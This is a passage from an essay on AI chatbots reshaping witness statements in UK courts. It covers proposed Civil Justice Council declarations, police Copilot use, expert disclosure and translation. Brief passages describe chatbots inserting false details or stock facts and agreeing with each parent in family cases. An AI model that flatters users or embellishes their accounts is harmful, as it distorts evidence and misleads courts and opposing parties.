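Asking the witness "Are you sure he knocked him down?" lets her sound certain. A better question is "Which way were you facing when you heard the bang?" The chatbot's sentence doesn't contain the answer, so she has to think about the evening itself. If she says she was facing the road and then turned round, she can't have seen the blow, and the barrister can show her the interview. Popplewell recommends this general approach because most mistaken witnesses are honest, and suggesting an innocent error works better than accusing them of lying.

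The question might fail if she has reread the new version for months and now pictures the blow and her view of it. The interview would then be the best remaining evidence of what she saw. If an officer had summarised her words with Copilot instead of recording them, the clue might have disappeared before any lawyer saw the case.

### Whether human drafting is any different

Lawyers and police officers were reshaping witnesses' accounts long before ChatGPT. Popplewell mentions a survey of practitioners in the Business and Property Courts, most of whom thought witness statements failed to reflect the witness's own evidence. Practice Direction 57AC was a response to that problem. Everything Leggatt described in 2013, including repeated drafts and rereading before trial, happened without AI. A solicitor could easily have turned the woman's sentence into an account of an assault by asking, "So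 he knocked him down?"

The mechanism is therefore old, and courts do not need a new theory of memory to deal with chatbots. The most obvious change is the cost. Skilled redrafting used to be expensive, so most people without lawyers did not get it, and clients with lawyers paid for each new version. A chatbot can produce ten versions in an evening for free. This may increase the risk to memory as well as the amount of polishing, because each version the witness reads exposes them again to any false detail it contains.

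A solicitor with bad habits affects only their own clients, but millions of people use the same few chatbots. Proctor warns that a chatbot may blend a witness's facts with material from other people's cases. If it gave the same stock detail to two claimants who had never met, a judge could mistake the match for corroboration. Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), reports that litigants in person increasingly use general chatbots. It found no study of how AI-assisted processes affect individuals in the UK justice system, so the size of the problem is unknown.

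The remaining difference is that a solicitor has professional duties. A solicitor who suggests false evidence can lose their career, and a good one will stop a client who starts to embellish. Nobody has that responsibility when a witness uses a chatbot at home. According to Proctor, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has said that improperly reformulating a witness's evidence is unacceptable when a lawyer does it and should be no more acceptable when AI helps. The principle is sound, but it is harder to enforce against a frightened witness who has never heard of it than against a lawyer.

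However, professional duty is an imperfect safeguard. It did not stop the officer in *Gibson* or prevent the overworked statements that most practitioners in the survey complained about.

Without AI, a litigant in person would often write their statement alone. Such a statement may be badly organised, but it is in the litigant's own words, which may be why Judge Oliver-Jones quite often found these statements better than solicitors' drafts. A litigant who has a chatbot draft the statement loses that advantage.

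## Proposed declarations for witnesses and rules for police

Civil witness statements should already be in the witness's own words, but the rules that require this do not mention chatbots. In October 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council (CJC) recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Witnesses of fact give evidence about events, not expert opinions.

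The group wants witnesses to give evidence in their own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It said it was concerned about the result of using AI, not the use itself or the tool. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. A witness could ask Copilot to correct the commas and still sign, as long as the substance was their own.

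Lawyers who sign statements in their professional role would not have to make the declaration. A solicitor might sign such a statement to explain why a client needs more time to file documents. But the exemption would not apply if the solicitor had attended a meeting at the centre of the dispute and gave evidence about it.

Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group made 15 recommendations. The group rejected a general duty to declare AI use in skeleton arguments (a party's legal argument) or statements of case (its claim or defence). Lawyers would remain responsible for the accuracy of both under their existing professional duties. They would therefore not have to make a new declaration to guard against false case law, although it makes up most of the AI errors that courts have noticed. This is reasonable because anyone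 can look up a citation and a regulator can discipline the lawyer who invented it. For lawyers, the group wants joint guidance from their regulators and a practice direction on checking AI output and the penalties for misusing it.

### What changed after the consultation

The Civil Justice Council agreed to set up the group in January 2025, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group published its first proposals on 17 February 2026 and took responses until 14 April. Its final recommendations differ from those proposals in several ways.

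| | February consultation | October recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the declaration for a witness of fact | The lawyer who helped to prepare the statement | The witness |
| What it rules out | AI generating the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it | AI generating or influencing the substantive content |
| Which statements | Trial statements prepared with a lawyer | Statements by witnesses of fact |
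| Experts | Explain any use beyond administrative tasks and name the tools | Declare AI that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail to test it |
| Permission to use AI | A possible rule on applying to the court | No requirement to apply |
| Litigants in person | Outside the group's remit | Still outside it, but urgent separate work recommended |

Reed Smith's account of the group's 30 June update describes a strong consensus that lawyers' professional duties were enough for documents such as skeleton arguments. Opinion was divided on witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). Respondents worried that AI could reshape evidence without anyone noticing. The group replied that many of these concerns were not new, and that it would have to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination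 could already deal with them. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group was also still considering whether a declaration would help the courts or merely complicate their work.

Having the witness sign the declaration instead of the solicitor probably makes it more accurate about what happened before the witness met a lawyer, because only the witness can know whether they had already discussed the accident with ChatGPT.

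The Civil Justice Council noted in February that law firms can have AI built into the software they use to record interviews and manage cases. If such a tool rewords an interview note before the solicitor drafts from it, the witness may honestly but wrongly declare that no AI influenced the statement. The safest arrangement would be for the witness and the solicitor both to sign, each for the part of the process they saw.

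### Which cases it would cover

The CJC can't make rules. It advises the Lord Chancellor (the minister in charge of the Ministry of Justice), the judiciary and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, as Pinsent Masons explain. The declaration will bind witnesses only if the committee drafts it and the Lord Chancellor approves it. Changes to the civil rules usually take effect in April or October, so even a quick decision would probably not affect witnesses before April 2027.

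Judges can already act on a doubtful statement without the proposed declaration. In *Godwin v Godwin*, where two witnesses had used ChatGPT on their statements, the court had ordered the witnesses to follow Practice Direction 57AC. The judge treated their evidence cautiously, which CMS sees as consistent with the practice direction's existing requirement that statements be in the witness's own words.

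The CJC also deals only with civil justice. Its declaration would cover a case like *Godwin*, but *Gibson* and *FGD* were criminal cases, *M v F* was in the Family Court, and the asylum and employment disputes were in tribunals. Those courts and tribunals have their own procedural rules, so other committees would have to adopt a similar declaration.

The declaration may also not cover people without lawyers. A litigant in person who describes events is a witness of fact and, on a literal reading, would have to make the declaration. But the group's terms of reference cover lawyers, and its February proposals applied only where a lawyer had helped to prepare the statement. If that limit stays, the declaration will miss many of the people most likely to have a chatbot write for them. The group has asked the council and the rule committee to consider guidance for litigants in person "as a matter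 of urgency". Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the group, has separately suggested a strict page limit for the outline of a litigant's case. That would help a judge who has 60 pages to read, but a short outline can still contain false details.

### What experts would disclose

Experts may properly use AI, so they would explain in their declaration how they used it, rather than state that they had not. An engineer might use AI to search thousands of sensor readings for signs of a fault. To challenge the conclusion, the other side would need to know how the search worked.

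Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the group's deputy chair, expects the declaration to cover the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the task. According to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), the declaration would name the tool only in exceptional cases. The February proposal would have required experts to name their tools, although the group already worried that this might seem to shift responsibility onto the tool.

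In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, 20% said they had used AI in that role. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, an independent social worker used Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and an addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and could not give the report much weight.

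At a conference in November, Smith urged experts to disclose their use of AI now, without waiting for the rule, and to discuss it with the solicitors who instruct them. Her advice is not binding, but experts who do not follow it may face searching questions in cross-examination.

### Four ways to use a chatbot

Some lawyers say they do not know what "influencing" a statement means and fear it could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Whether it does depends on what the witness uses AI for.

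Suppose a Polish delivery driver sees a van hit a cyclist, and the cyclist's solicitor asks her for a statement. If she writes it herself in English and only checks the spelling, she can make the declaration. The February paper classed spelling and grammar correction as "administrative uses", along with transcription, formatting and accessibility software, because they do not produce substantive content. But some tools also offer to rewrite sentences. If she types "he must of seen her" and accepts "he saw her", the substance of her statement changes from a guess to an observation, even though she thought she was fixing her grammar.

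If a witness writes her statement in Polish and ChatGPT translates it, it would be a mistake to treat her evidence as AI-generated, even though the tool produces every English word. Civil witnesses are supposed to make statements in their own language, so her evidence is the Polish text, and the declaration should apply to that. The accuracy of the English is a separate matter, which the translator must certify under the existing rules.

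In February the group asked whether to allow publicly available machine translation if the party named the tool and the other side could use it to check the result. It thought that allowing only lawyers to use such translation would be "unduly restrictive". But checking a translation with the same tool is a poor safeguard, because the tool may repeat its mistake. Someone who reads Polish should compare the disputed sentences with the original.

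A chronology made by a chatbot is harder to classify. The driver might upload her delivery records, call log and text messages from that afternoon, ask for a list of events in order, and then write her statement unaided. If the list puts the collision at 3.40 pm and she copies that time, the AI has influenced the substance of her statement. It may also have influenced what she left out. Yet she could have made the same list by hand, and solicitors routinely prepare chronologies for witnesses.

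The lawyers' objection is convincing on this point. Under the group's scheme, a lawyer could file an AI-made chronology without declaring anything, because it counts as an advocacy document, but a witness who read the same chronology before writing her statement might be unable to sign the declaration. It would be more sensible to treat the chronology as a document she consulted. Trial statements in the Business and Property Courts must already list such documents, and the other side could compare the chronology with the call log.

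A chatbot's first draft is easy to classify. If the driver types three lines about the crash and the chatbot returns two pages, she can't honestly make the declaration, even if she corrects the draft. She also couldn't make it if she put the draft aside and rewrote every sentence, because its details might remain in her version. A rule that covered only "generated" content might let her sign, since she wrote all the words herself. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had written a sentence themselves often forgot that the idea in it had come from a chatbot. The word "influenced" is therefore useful, despite the trouble it causes with the chronology.

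It is less clear whether the declaration would rule out an AI-worded account. Suppose the driver gives ChatGPT a complete statement and asks it to improve the English without changing any facts. ChatGPT would replace the witness's own words, which the group wants to protect, but it might not change the "substantive content", which is what the group's test covers. February's wording had a list of verbs that expressly included rephrasing. The rule committee could remove most of the doubt by restoring that list and adding that a tool influences a statement if it suggests a fact or changes how certain the witness sounds. The committee would also have to decide how to treat chronologies.

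### Should witnesses use AI at all?

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has a stricter rule, which requires affidavits and witness statements to state that nobody used AI to generate their content. A party needs the court's permission to use AI even for an exhibit or annex, and can seek it only in exceptional cases. Singapore is more permissive and lets people use AI to prepare court documents without disclosing it, but a court can ask them to declare that they followed the courts' guidance.

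A ban is easy to explain. A solicitor can tell a client not to discuss the accident with a chatbot, whereas a client told to avoid being influenced may think this happens only to other people. The memory experiments also give some support to a ban, because a witness who has accepted a false detail can't reliably recognise it afterwards. A further argument, in City AM's *How can we trust the justice system when AI is hallucinating evidence?*, is that civil justice depends on a traceable person being responsible for each document, while AI can infer facts and fill gaps.

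But a ban would be hard to apply as AI becomes part of ordinary software. The working group itself expected that it might soon be difficult to tell when and how someone had used AI in a document. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members represent injured people, opposed even a declaration. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports the association's argument that a declaration would reduce efficiency and lead to satellite litigation, meaning expensive disputes about how a party prepared its case. This danger is real, because a defendant could question an injured cyclist at length about his grammar software instead of the accident. Judges could limit such questions to cases where the wording of a disputed fact matters.

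#### People who need the help

AI may most benefit witnesses who can't afford a lawyer. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, issued in October 2025, says a chatbot may be some litigants' only source of advice. In February the working group said that discouraging its use would be undesirable for this reason.

A tenant suing over damp might write two angry pages about her landlord and forget to say when the damp began. If a chatbot asks her for the date, whom she told and whether she has photographs, it helps her give evidence she already has. In *Warrener-Iglesias*, Judge Ferguson compared this kind of prompting to a solicitor's work. The risk increases when the chatbot also suggests the answers.

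Questions alone may not be enough for disabled witnesses. Someone who can't speak or use a keyboard easily may write with a device that predicts whole phrases for the user to select. The February paper classed accessibility software as an administrative use, which it defined as one that does not generate substantive content, but a phrase-predicting device arguably does generate such content. The witness may intend every word and still be unable to say that the software had no influence. Civil courts already have to consider how a vulnerable witness can take part fairly, so a judge could approve the device and ask for a record of the phrases it offered.

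People with little English also risk losing the case because of how they write. A rule that penalised every use of AI could favour fluent witnesses over accurate ones. An interpreter at the hearing, like the one in *Kaloudi Tsikni*, protects these witnesses better than ordering them to write in imperfect English.

It is less certain how often AI improves a litigant's position. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that the justice system measures AI's efficiency rather than whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, reports a warning that litigants' use of AI in family cases could undermine efforts to calm disputes. A chatbot that agrees with each parent could easily have that effect.

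These arguments favour allowing AI to help draw out, translate or format what a witness knows, but not to make the evidence more persuasive. The proposed declaration does not separate the two very well, because it only lets witnesses deny that AI influenced the substance. A witness who had legitimate help and is unsure whether it counts needs room to explain. Practice Direction 32 already requires witnesses to explain how their statements were prepared, so the driver could tell the judge more than a denial would by writing, "I wrote this in Polish. ChatGPT translated it, and my Polish text is attached."

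### Would a declaration stop a dishonest witness?

A witness who is willing to lie about a car accident will also lie about using ChatGPT. Witnesses already sign a statement of truth and risk prison for contempt if they have no honest belief in what it verifies, so a declaration about AI would add little deterrence. It was not designed for witnesses who set out to deceive, because the February consultation excluded the deliberate use of AI to put false evidence before a court.

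A declaration that AI did not influence a statement could make a lying witness easier to catch. If he claims that a traffic light was red, the other side may be unable to prove what colour it was, but his chat history could prove that he asked an AI for a story in which it was red. The chat would also prove his declaration false, and the judge might then doubt the rest of his evidence. This depends on somebody obtaining the chat, which he may have deleted.

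The declaration would probably affect honest witnesses more than dishonest ones. Many witnesses do not know that asking a chatbot to strengthen their account is a problem, and a solicitor who has to explain the declaration would tell them. The best time to do so is at first contact, because by the time the witness signs, the chatbot may already have influenced their memory, and a warning can then only prompt them to admit using it.

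The declaration could also penalise careful witnesses and reward those who hide their use of AI, if judges give less weight to every statement whose maker admits using it. The Northern Ireland tribunal in *Humphrey v Martin* avoided this by accepting the clinic owner's admission and considering whether anyone had a specific concern about the content. Civil judges would need to take a similar approach for the declaration to encourage honesty.

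Even an honest declaration would not cover rehearsal. A witness could write a statement without AI, sign it in March, and practise answers with a chatbot in June without making the declaration false.

### Rules for police and prosecutors

The problem in *R v FGD* was rehearsal. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice May thought the case was unlikely to be an isolated one. She referred to the CJC's consultation and suggested that the Crown Prosecution Service, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing policy, "may wish to consider" how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings.

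Her suggestion placed no duty on the rule committee, the police chiefs or the CPS. Of the three, only the committee can draft rules that bind everyone in a criminal court. The police chiefs could recommend a common policy to forces, and the CPS could tell its prosecutors what to ask before they rely on a statement.

In the same month, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, asked some forces to pause using AI to prepare court documents. A pause could have prevented further damage quickly, without waiting for a committee. But chief constables control their own forces and could refuse. Because he did not ask every force, a victim's protection could still depend on where she lived.

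The Court of Appeal intervened next, condemning the officer's method in *Gibson* in September. This is the most forceful official statement on the subject. Individual forces also set conditions for using Copilot, such as Kent's arrangements for keeping prompts. The senior Derbyshire detective is under investigation for allegedly ignoring one such condition.

Copying the civil declaration into criminal procedure would not solve the problem in *Gibson*. The victim would declare that AI had not influenced her statement, but she might not know that the officer had used it. She could then give a false assurance on behalf of the officer who misled her. The officer who prepares the text should make the declaration instead, because that officer knows whether AI was used.

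The prosecutor also needs a way to check a statement that an officer used AI to prepare. If the officer had to keep the interview recording, the prompts and the chatbot's first output, the prosecutor could compare them with the finished statement before using it. This would take time in a busy office, but only for these statements. The requirement would probably also discourage officers from using AI for statements.

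Complainants and other witnesses need a warning rather than another form. The police could give it when they take the first account and repeat it when the trial date is set. According to May's judgment, typing an account into an open chatbot could make a witness's personal information public in ways they never expected. This practical reason might persuade people who know nothing about coaching. As part of the warning, the police should also tell anyone who has already used a chatbot to keep the conversation.

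### What judges and coroners can do now

The October 2025 guidance does not require lawyers to mention AI if they use it responsibly, though this depends on the context. A judge who suspects that a litigant in person has used a chatbot to prepare a document may ask about it and what checks they made, and explain that they are responsible for the contents.

Those questions are better for checking law than for checking what a witness remembers. For a witness statement, a judge could more usefully ask what the litigant typed into the chatbot and whether the conversation still exists.

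The judiciary has also published its own rules in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026), which covers how judges use AI and the safeguards that apply. Judges may use AI to support their work but not to replace their decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. This matters for testimony because a judge who relied on an AI summary of a witness statement could miss hesitation that the witness had carefully left in.

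These measures have very different legal force:

| Measure | Whom it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Own-words requirement in Practice Directions 32 and 57AC | Civil witnesses and their lawyers | Binding |
| Ban on witness coaching | Anyone preparing a witness | Binding |
| Condemnation of the officer's method in *Gibson* | Police and prosecutors | Strong judicial guidance, but arguably not binding precedent |
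| October 2025 guidance on AI | Judges | Guidance |
| Kent Police's Copilot procedure | Officers in that force | Internal policy |
| Murray's request for a pause | The forces he asked | Request |
| Declarations on AI in statements and expert reports | Civil witnesses of fact and experts | Proposal |

The proposal can become binding only if the Lord Chancellor, who heads the Ministry of Justice, approves it. The ministry generally favours AI, and in July 2025 it published a plan to use more of it in courts, prisons and probation. That plan does not conflict with a declaration for witnesses, because a court can use software to arrange hearings and still require witnesses to describe what they saw in their own words.

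Coroners, who investigate certain deaths, have particular reason to ask about AI because they can sometimes accept written evidence without calling its author, for instance if nobody is likely to dispute it. Dolan and Hill report that AI-generated content is already appearing in inquests. If a nurse told a chatbot that she looked in on a patient twice during the night, and it wrote that she checked "regularly", the family might have no reason to question her statement, but the coroner would need to know about the change. This does not require a new rule, because coroners who ask for a statement can already direct its author to explain how they prepared it and to keep any earlier draft.
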